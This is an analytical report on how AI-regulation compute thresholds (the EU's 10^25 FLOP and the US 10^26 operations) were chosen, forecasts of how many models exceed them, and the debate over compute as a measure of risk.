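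The Future Society put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in one table and 2.15 × 10^25 in another. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 2.1 × 10^25. The Future Society's study lists Epoch's database among its general sources, but the link goes to an Epoch article on hardware trends, and the study gives no source for the GPT-4 figure. The figure may have come from Epoch or from the second-hand reports that Epoch relied on.

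After the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, used the study in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker 2023, version dated 10 December). He called 10^25 too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, "potentially Gemini" and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would also cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He referred readers to The Future Society for the list of models above the threshold, but the study has no figure for Gemini, so his claim about that model must have come from elsewhere.

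Google announced the Gemini models on 6 December, the date in the leaked draft's file name, and did not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Given this timing, an outside estimate for Gemini is very unlikely to have determined the number in the draft.

### How firmly GPT-4 was above the line

The estimate for GPT-4 was only about twice the threshold. If the true figure was half the estimate, GPT-4 used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 5 per cent above the threshold. A slightly larger error would put GPT-4 below it.

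Errors of that size could easily arise from the inputs. To calculate costs, The Future Society assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the middle of a range from 20,000 to 30,000. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, 25,000 of them would perform 2.15 × 10^25 operations in 91 days. With the same 91 days but different assumptions about the hardware, the results are:

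- 20,000 chips at 20 per cent utilisation perform 9.8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.
- 30,000 chips at 60 per cent utilisation perform 4.4 × 10^25 operations, more than four times the threshold.

The utilisation figures are the lowest and highest that Erben and colleagues consider possible. Both are unlikely, but an outsider in 2023 could not have ruled out either from the chip count alone.

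Epoch's confidence labels allow a rough calculation of the probability that a model was really below 10^25 FLOP. If errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale and are equally likely in both directions, this probability depends on the width of the range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| The true value is within a factor of | Chance that GPT-4 was below 10^25 | Chance that Gemini Ultra was below 10^25 |
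|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | Under 1% |
| 3 (Epoch's "confident") | 13% | 1% |
| 10 ("likely") | 30% | 13% |
| 31 ("speculative") | 36% | 22% |

Epoch's documentation labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 "speculative", which implies a more than one-in-three chance that GPT-4, the model most people associated with the new category, would have fallen outside the automatic presumption. The legal count also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data, which reduces that chance somewhat. If the line was set at 10^25 to cover GPT-4, that was a reasonable bet, but it left little margin. A line at 5 × 10^24 would have doubled the margin, but it would have been a less round number and perhaps covered a few more models.

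This uncertainty matters less once the law applies, because developers know how much compute they used. The Commission took the same view at a press briefing on 11 December. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which relied on a TechCrunch report, officials said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. Whether it applied to existing models had apparently not come up in the negotiations. The officials said companies were "best placed to make this assessment" and the rules "were not written with certain companies in mind".

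Three days after the agreement, the Commission had not said which models the 10^25 threshold covered, and press reports differed on how many there were. Silicon UK repeated a report in the Guardian that the top tier applied to only one model at the time, GPT-4. Science|Business' *AI Act agreement gets mixed reaction European tech* described the tier as a "handful of ultra-powerful systems".

### Did the number come from a tracker?

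None of the texts from the negotiations refers to Epoch or the AI Index. If an official had taken 10^25 from either, we would expect a draft, a recital or a later explanation to mention it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a later analysis of the agreement published on ai-regulation.com, credits the "Center for AI Governance" with the idea of regulating capable models by compute. Its footnote cites *Compute Trends Across Three Eras*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. This links people who built the tracker to the general idea, but the study measures how fast training compute grew, and its curve has no break at 10^25 that could have suggested a threshold. The analysis also repeats the British paper's mistake of defining FLOPs as operations per second.

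A tracker more plausibly influenced the threshold through advisers who used it. The Future Society is the obvious candidate, since it published a relevant table at the right time and named Epoch as a source. However, it recommended 10^24. Negotiators could have used the table and ignored the recommendation, but there is no evidence that they did. A July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI gave 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off for potentially dangerous models, and an American executive order used the same figure that October. Either could explain the November draft, but not the move to 10^25.

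The Joint Research Centre had direct access to the Commission and, according to the editors' note to the study by Erben and colleagues, had given scientific support throughout the legislative process since 2020. It may therefore have advised on the threshold informally. The only dedicated work the editors describe is an internal study of the chapter on general-purpose models, which the centre began after the agreement of December 2023, too late to inform the threshold, and completed in 2024. The study offered preliminary insights into compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risks, and concluded, among other things, that further scientific work was necessary. This suggests that no detailed technical case for 10^25 already existed, although there could still have been a short note or a conversation.

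Most of the evidence suggests that the negotiators set the threshold to cover GPT-4 and later models. Reports on the talks repeatedly used GPT-4 as the example of a model that needed extra rules. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and GPT-4 was widely considered the most advanced in 2023. 10^25 was the highest power of ten under discussion that GPT-4 probably exceeded. The European Commission has since said in its published answers about the Act that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

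The Commission's remark that the negotiators had not discussed existing models is evidence against this explanation, though an official might have said this to avoid appearing to target OpenAI. The negotiators could also have reached 10^25 without looking at any estimate, as a compromise between a camp that wanted 10^24 and one that wanted 10^26, since it is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

Even if the negotiators chose the threshold to fit GPT-4, that would also not show that a tracker was involved. OpenAI had published no compute figure, so they would have needed an outside estimate, but one based on the reported number of chips was available from sources other than Epoch.

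The evidence therefore does not support any of the three levels of use for the number in Article 51. The drafts do not cite a tracker, contain a calculation that depends on one, or explain the choice. The Future Society cited Epoch, and Hacker cited The Future Society after the deal, but neither citation shows what the negotiators read. Minutes of the talks between 28 November and 6 December, or a Commission paper explaining the change, could still show a connection.

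### Updating a number without a recorded reason

The missing explanation makes it harder for the Commission to fulfil its duty to keep the threshold current, because the two developments named in Article 51(3) favor moving it in opposite directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware lets more companies pass it, which is a reason to raise it if the category should remain small.

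Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it was meant to mark a level of danger that GPT-4 had roughly reached in 2023, it should fall as algorithms improve. If it was meant to pick out the leading models of any given year, it should rise as those models use more compute. GPT-4 used about twice the threshold, and Epoch estimates that Grok-3, released less than two years later, used 46 times the threshold. The Commission's published answers fit the second purpose better, since they describe the category as the most advanced models "at that point in time". Erben and colleagues nevertheless say that which models the threshold should capture may need clarification, and that science alone cannot settle the question.

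By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Commission had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

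## Counting the models above the EU line

The EU's threshold is fixed, but the largest training runs keep growing. At 4.5 times a year, near the middle of recent estimates, they grow tenfold in about 18 months. A somewhat slower or faster trend makes little difference, as it would take 20 months at four times a year and 17 months at five.

If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023, it would be 38 times the threshold by February 2025, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released that month. By August 2026, when the Commission could start to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, it would be about 340 times the threshold. As the largest runs grow, more models fall between them and the threshold, and more companies can afford to train such models as computing becomes cheaper. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate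 of only $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore needs to know how many models its threshold covers now and how many it will cover in a few years.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla tried to answer this in their study for the JRC. It is one of six studies by a pool of 15 outside experts, whom the JRC managed in close collaboration with the EU AI Office. Besides the JRC's disclaimer, the study has a caveat that no author necessarily agrees with every claim in it. Two of the four have close ties to the trackers. Sevilla is Epoch's director, and he and Heim worked together on *Compute Trends*, the study for which researchers first built Epoch's database.

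Erben and colleagues used Epoch's data to forecast the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP in August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. They seem to have extended two curves fitted to past counts, and their caption gives the lowest and highest values on either curve as 25 and 2,007. Those values cover all three dates together, so quoting them as the range for August 2026 would be wrong. They also differ eighty-fold within one year, which makes the range of little use for planning.

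The lower end was soon out of date, because Epoch listed more than 30 such models by September 2025. The upper end is hard to believe. It is well above the 1,128 notable models in Epoch's database, which include models of all sizes from several decades. Cost alone does not rule it out, since 2,000 training runs at $7 million each would total $14 billion. But a great many developers would need a reason to train models of this size from scratch.

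Erben and colleagues nevertheless rely on the upper part of the forecast when they discuss staffing. They write that "aggressive projections" indicate hundreds of models above the threshold by 2026, more than the regulator might be able to assess. "Aggressive" is a fair label, but someone who reads the sentence without the chart won't learn that the same forecast includes far lower numbers.

They advise raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current one covers too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They would prefer a category of the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which the regulator could examine properly.

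At first, 10^26 would have been too high for that purpose. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list from mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. Eight models have no estimate, and some of those may also be above 10^26. Epoch's forecast, described below, suggests that the category would have reached the intended size during 2026 and outgrown it by the start of 2027. A tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about 18 months of growth, so the advice to keep reviewing the threshold matters at least as much as the new number.

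The study is less clear about how those reviews should work. In the executive summary, Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, covering the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient algorithms. In the main text, they prefer continuous assessment by a permanent body and present it as an alternative to fixed intervals. They note in the summary that the Commission could do both, but an official could quote either version as the study's advice. With reviews every six months, each new threshold would have to allow for the largest training run doubling in size before the next review.

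### How researchers forecast the number of models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published with an interactive tool, starts from the reasons why the number of models above the EU line rises. The simplest method, extending a curve of past counts, does not account for those reasons.

The forecast begins with the largest training run of each year. Epoch divides the cost of the biggest computing cluster by the price of a chip, then multiplies the number of chips by their effective speed and the length of the run. For early 2025, it assumes a cluster worth about $3 billion and a run of 100 days. At $30,000 per H100 chip, which is within Epoch's range of $24,000 to $48,000, and 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation is:

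100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is fairly close to the estimate for Grok-3. The match is only a weak check, because Epoch chose its starting values partly with Grok-3 in mind.

In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch first assumed about $300 billion but lowered the figure after calculating that the training runs would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

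Epoch then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and how their training compute will compare with that of the largest run. It assumes the pattern since 2010 will roughly continue, with a few models close to the largest and many far smaller. The median scenario has 162 notable models in 2030, 11 of them with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, Epoch draws models at random from this distribution and counts those above a chosen threshold.

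Kumar and Manning published a separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a month before Epoch's. The table compares the main results.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 30 models | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |

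Kumar and Manning's range is a 90 per cent interval, while Epoch's runs between two scenarios that it considers plausible extremes. In the conservative one, spending on the biggest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest training run. The aggressive one has a $1 trillion cluster and 56 such models. Epoch gives neither scenario a probability but considers the aggressive one unlikely because of the electricity training would need.

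The count in 2030 depends less on spending than on how many models developers release and how compute varies among them. By then, the largest run is far above 10^26 FLOP in all three scenarios, so most of the models that pass this threshold use much less compute than the leading ones. The variation in compute is uncertain, and the predicted count can change by a factor of two if Epoch bases the forecast on the pattern from one unusual year rather than another.

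Epoch tested the method on past data. With data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These results are encouraging, but the test extended the trend in training compute instead of deriving it from spending, so it is no evidence for the spending estimates. An error of five models also matters much more at a threshold that ten models pass than at one that fifty pass.

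Kumar and Manning think their median estimates are probably too low. But even their upper limit for 10^25 is less than a sixth of the highest value in the JRC study, even though their limit is for a date more than two years later. An official who quotes only 2,007 is therefore using a number far above the other forecasts.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models would pass it each year from 2025 to 2028. That is about the number Erben and colleagues want, and it would stay nearly constant without further decisions. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold in the meantime. Grok-3's release would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, above the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues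 add that leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose about their own runs.

The people behind these forecasts have ties to each other and to government. Epoch thanks Erben for comments on its draft, and an official at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for his support and input throughout the project. Epoch does not say in the acknowledgement what the department wanted the forecast for.

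### What Epoch's count includes

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had the headline "Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4". The list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. The newest, including Claude Opus 4 and Google's video model Veo 3, date from May 2025, so anyone who consults the list in 2026 sees the market as it was in mid-2025.

The 33 models come from only 12 developers, so the AI Office has far fewer companies than models to deal with. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. Epoch has high-precision estimates for nine models, low-precision estimates for 14 and speculative judgements for the remaining ten. It also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would be 55.

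Epoch's list also differs from the set of models that the law covers, because the Act requires more than 10^25 operations and Epoch includes models with at least that many. Inflection-2 is on the list because its developer reported 10^25 FLOP, which, taken literally, does not exceed the legal threshold. Inflection-2.5 is more doubtful, because Inflection said it had used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. Epoch assumed that it had needed at least as much compute as Inflection-2, its weaker predecessor.

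The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, according to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law. The list is cumulative, so it still includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has discontinued.

Counts may also differ because they treat modified versions of a model differently. Epoch counts training runs, so its forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, as a single model. Guidance that Epoch cites would treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Few companies would use that much compute to adapt someone else's model,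 so this difference probably has little effect on the total.

A more common mistake is to treat a count of notable models as a count of all models. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch's forecast extends the trend in this last group, so it may miss three-quarters of the models at thresholds far below the compute of the leading training runs.

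So far, the error is much smaller at 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size costs about $7 million, which is still enough to make a model notable. The minimum is now about $5 million, 1 per cent of the $500 million that Bengio and colleagues give for a leading run. As leading runs become more expensive and computing becomes cheaper, a run of 10^25 FLOP will soon cost less than the minimum. Models just above the EU's threshold will then count as notable only if they qualify in another way, such as by their number of users, and a count of notable models will increasingly underestimate the number the law covers.

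Old counts also still circulate alongside newer ones. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a website that advises compliance teams, wrote that Epoch's April 2026 data listed 12 models above the threshold. In May, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) announced that the number had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Epoch had already published a count of over 30 the previous September, so that jump did not happen, whatever the 12 referred to. Another post on the site again stated that 12 models were "already in scope".

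The May article also claims that training compute at the frontier grew 44-fold a year from 2023 to 2026. Three years at that rate would multiply compute by about 85,000. The most likely explanation is a lost decimal point, since 4.4-fold growth would agree with Epoch's other estimates. These errors are on a commercial website rather than in a public document, but its readers decide whether their companies must notify the Commission. A developer whose model is not among the 12 could wrongly conclude that it has no extra duties, when those duties depend on the compute it actually used.

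### The dispute over compute as a test of risk

Better counts would not settle whether a law should rely on training compute. In 2024, Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter. They accepted that it is an imperfect measure of risk, but argued that no other measure was as suitable for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Developers can estimate compute before training, outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and it tends to rise with capability. In their view, a model that exceeds the threshold should be evaluated, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs.

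Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a critique of compute thresholds the same year. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argued that the link between compute and capability is becoming harder to predict, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She found no clear scientific justification for either 10^25 or 10^26. She also objected that such thresholds ignore data quality and better training methods, and that a fixed number quickly becomes obsolete.

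The evidence supports part of each position. The JRC study reproduces an Epoch chart of 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly produce models better at predicting the next piece of text. According to Erben and colleagues, compute also predicts average scores across many tasks, though more weakly, but it does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. The last finding favours Hooker, because a model's danger may lie in a single ability, such as writing malicious code, and a high average score is weak evidence of that ability.

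Erben and colleagues respond to the problem of small but capable models by pointing to Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. This is reasonable if the Commission uses the power. But someone has to find the dangerous capability first, possibly after the model's release, whereas the main advantage of compute is that it gives an early signal.

Erben and colleagues largely concede that the thresholds are arbitrary and propose the 10 to 20 most advanced models as a better basis. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But whether a model falls within that group does not show whether it is risky, and they acknowledge that the relationship between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood.

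Their answer on data quality is weaker. They say that methods which achieve more with less compute "should be reflected in threshold adjustments", which would mean lowering the threshold. Elsewhere in the study they call lowering it a last resort, and they mainly recommend raising it tenfold. They also leave out the computing a model uses while it answers, reasoning that this happens downstream of the developer. That reasoning is hard to apply to a model like o1, since OpenAI runs the model for its customers and provides the extra computing itself.

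Hooker mainly criticises compute as a measure of risk, while Heim and Koessler defend it as a way to select models for closer examination, so they disagree less than it first appears. The Act goes further than Heim and Koessler propose, because developers whose models pass 10^25 must reduce risk as well as evaluate the models. Hooker's objections therefore apply more strongly to the Act than to Heim and Koessler's proposal.

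People who accept a compute threshold still disagree on whether to raise or lower it. Companies have complained about the regulatory burden of the Act, and a higher threshold would exempt more of their models. It would also have helped Mistral, the EU's leading developer, because Epoch estimates that Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2 were each trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But in 2023 The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost less than half a per cent of the investment in a model of this size, even under the Parliament's stricter proposal. That percentage is probably higher now because such a model has become cheaper to train, but the estimate suggests that the burden was modest for large companies. The regulator's limited capacity is a better argument for a higher threshold than the burden on companies.

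The main argument for a lower threshold is that algorithms are improving. Epoch reports estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a developer in August 2026 could match the original GPT-4 with between 7 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the higher figure is less than a third of the threshold. If legislators regarded GPT-4's abilities as dangerous in themselves, the threshold now excludes many models that have those abilities.

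Lowering the threshold enough to include those models could add hundreds to the category, most of them far behind the leaders. Erben and colleagues reply that the same ability may also become less dangerous as society adapts, for example because defenders get better models too. This is plausible for some risks, such as common cyberattacks, but less reassuring where defences take years to build.

### The guidelines and the unchanged threshold

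The Commission published guidelines for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for these models took effect. According to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the Commission wanted to counter criticism from companies and give them more clarity. The guidelines left the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 because the Commission can change that number only through a delegated act, a formal measure that amends details of a law.

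The Commission did change a different number, its guide to how much compute a model needs to count as general-purpose, which the Act does not specify. It proposed 10^22 FLOP in its consultation and raised this to 10^23 in the final guidelines. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, explains that reaching this number is not enough, because a model that does only one thing, such as forecasting the weather, does not qualify however much compute it used.

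The increase from 10^22 FLOP in the proposal to 10^23 in the final guide excludes many small models that would otherwise have counted as general-purpose. By the standard formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, but needs about 17 trillion to reach 10^23.

The new number, 10^23, matches Epoch's cut-off for "large-scale" models, and the JRC's experts commented on the guidelines during the consultation. This is a more direct link from the trackers to the Commission than any on record for 10^25. But it does not show that the Commission took the number from Epoch, because 10^23 is also the next power of ten above the proposal.

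In February 2026, the Commission seemed ready to reconsider the higher threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note lists "systemic-risk criteria" among the lower priorities. If these are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, the Commission was postponing work on the route that Erben and colleagues offer in reply to Hooker.

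Two months later, the Commission had still made no commitment, and Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. He described the question as a test of whether the Act could adapt to the market and remain predictable. Developers have an interest in both, because a higher threshold would spare some of them the extra duties, and a company planning a training run months ahead needs to know which rules will apply when the run finishes.

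The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Article 51 in *AI Act Documents* still set the threshold at 10^25 in early September 2026. The Commission had not acted on advice, based partly on Epoch's data, to raise it to 10^26.

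## The American line at 10^26 operations

The United States began using 10^26 operations as a threshold on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order lasted less than 15 months, but California and New York later wrote the same number into law. No known model had used that much compute when Biden signed the order, but by the time California's law took effect in 2026, at least one company had passed the threshold several times over.

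### What the order required

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected finished models from theft, and the results of tests in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

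The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered. According to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, experts did not know how to identify sufficiently dangerous models. Until the Secretary defined them, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The section that contains these numbers includes no reason or source for either.

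The same section also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. The interim test for those models was again 10^26 operations. Since the same number was used for two different sets of risks, the drafters probably chose it as a general marker of scale.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 10^15 operations per second each. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 25,000 older A100 chips that The Future Society assumed for GPT-4 would take about 14 months to do the same at 35 per cent utilisation. In practice, a company needed a new generation of hardware to pass the threshold for models.

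Passing the American line had milder consequences than passing the European one. The order explicitly required only that companies report. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a model failed its safety tests. A badly placed line would therefore have made companies file some unnecessary reports or left the government uninformed about some models.

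### An official's remark and the estimate behind it

The best evidence of the threshold's purpose is a Time article, *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*. In it, Henshall (2023) reported that an administration official had said at a briefing that the threshold was meant to exclude then-current models but would probably include the next generation of leading ones. Henshall does not name the official and got the remark from Scharre, who attended the briefing, so the public record contains only a paraphrase. CNAS (2023) reproduced the passage on its website, but that is not independent confirmation.

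To set a threshold with that aim, officials needed some idea of how much compute the largest existing model had used and how much larger the next models would be, since a line too far above GPT-4 would have covered nothing for years. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line was almost five times higher. If the largest training run grew fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 10^26 in about 13 months, or roughly half a year after the order.

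But the estimate did not have to be precise. If officials wanted a power of ten, any figure for GPT-4 between 10^25 and 10^26 would have led them to the same threshold. Epoch's estimate is in that range, and would still be if it were halved or quadrupled.

Officials may have used Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which Henshall mentions shortly before the official's remark, but Henshall gives it as background and does not attribute it to the administration. Officials could also have asked the developers. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that almost all the companies the requirement could cover were already working voluntarily with the government on AI safety. A third possible source is the July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which gave 10^26 as an example of a cut-off. Neither the order nor the reported remark indicates which of these, if any,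 the officials used.

Officials with only public estimates could not have been sure that existing models were below the line. On the assumptions used earlier for the EU's threshold, Epoch's "speculative" label implies a 23 per cent chance that training GPT-4 had already taken more than 10^26 operations. Epoch later estimated that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced five weeks after the order, reached half the threshold.

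The remark also does not fit the biological threshold. Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (April 2024) reports that no publicly known model exceeded 10^26 operations, but that one trained on biological data seemed to exceed 10^23. This was probably xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers described in 2023. Epoch estimated its training compute at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The biological threshold therefore probably excluded the American models of the time, but not all models.

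Heim's article includes a chart of training compute with the American and European thresholds drawn across it, and the caption refers readers to Epoch's database for the data. Heim drew the lines after Biden had signed the order and the EU had agreed on its Act, so the chart is evidence that researchers used the legal numbers. It is not evidence that officials derived the thresholds from the curve, though someone who sees the chart today could easily conclude that they did.

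### Commerce's count of affected companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, surveyed developers in January 2024 and then drafted a permanent rule. It published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, on 11 September. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

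BIS kept 10^26 but changed the test for computing clusters. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required all the machines to be in one data centre. Its staff had evidently reviewed the order's technical conditions, and they asked for public comments on the thresholds, but they did not explain why BIS had kept 10^26.

They did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as in Epoch's formula. Without that rule, a company could have counted the pair as one and reported 7.5 × 10^25 operations for a run that Epoch would put at 1.5 × 10^26.

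The proposed rule also narrowed the test by applying the 10^26 threshold to each training run, whereas the order applied it to the total operations used to train a model. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to refine it in a separate run, the model would exceed the order's threshold, but neither run would exceed the rule's.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It added that the compute threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing in a footnote *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, an April 2024 article by Robi Rahman, David Owen and Josh You of Epoch AI. The two statements are compatible because the company count also includes owners of large clusters, who might not have trained any model above the compute threshold.

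The citation comes in a passage about small businesses. American agencies must normally analyse how a proposed rule would affect small organisations, unless they certify that it will not significantly affect a substantial number of them. Commerce's lawyers certified this, arguing that only well-resourced technology companies could afford so much computing. They supported the argument with Epoch's data, which showed how few models came near the threshold.

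Epoch's data counts as used, though only narrowly. Without it, BIS would have had to drop or replace the claim about existing models, but the certification could still have relied on the cost of computing. The data was not decisive for the threshold, because BIS took 10^26 from the order.

Epoch had also counted models that already existed in April, while the rule would apply to training runs up to six months in the future. If training compute grows four to five times a year, the largest run roughly doubles in size in the five months between Epoch's article and the proposal. BIS acknowledged that more companies would pass the line as the technology advanced, but expected that updates to the threshold might limit the increase.

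Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

### How the number spread

BIS used 10^26 again in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS (2025) issued on 13 January, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights (a trained model's parameters). The weight restrictions applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The threshold started at 10^26 operations of training compute and would have risen if someone published the weights of a model trained with more. Exporters would have needed an estimate of the compute used to train the most heavily trained open model. For Llama 3.1 405B, they could have calculated one from Meta's disclosures.

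Most of the rule's requirements would have taken effect on 15 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement.

In 2024, while the order was still in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

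New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost test. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. Arizona legislators proposed a bill with New York's original criteria.

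The wording of these laws suggests that drafters copied from one another. Biden's order refers to "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and both California bills repeat the phrase. New York's original text instead uses the Commerce rule's wording, "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". The EU also borrowed from the order, since the AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation is the same word for word. This makes it more likely that the 10^26 in the EU's November 2023 draft came from the order too, but does not prove it.

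Not every American rule copied the 10^26 threshold. Treasury officials wanted to restrict investment in models well behind the frontier, so they chose lower numbers for their rule on Chinese AI companies. The rule, in force since January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for biological data, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others starting at 10^23.

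| Instrument | Test | Outcome | Use of the trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked January 2025 | No source named with the numbers; level not established |
| Commerce reporting rule | 10^26 per training run | Not final when the order ended | Epoch cited and used, for the effect on small businesses |
| AI diffusion rule | 10^26, adjustable | Withdrawn May 2025 | Not established |
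| SB 1047 | 10^26 and a cost test | Vetoed September 2024 | Not established |
| SB 53 | 10^26, with a revenue test for further duties | In force January 2026 | Not established |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 and a cost test, later a revenue test | In force January 2027 | Not established |

A preamble or a legislative analysis may cite Epoch or the AI Index on some other point, but that would not by itself show that a tracker supplied the threshold, because the drafters had a complete legal definition available.

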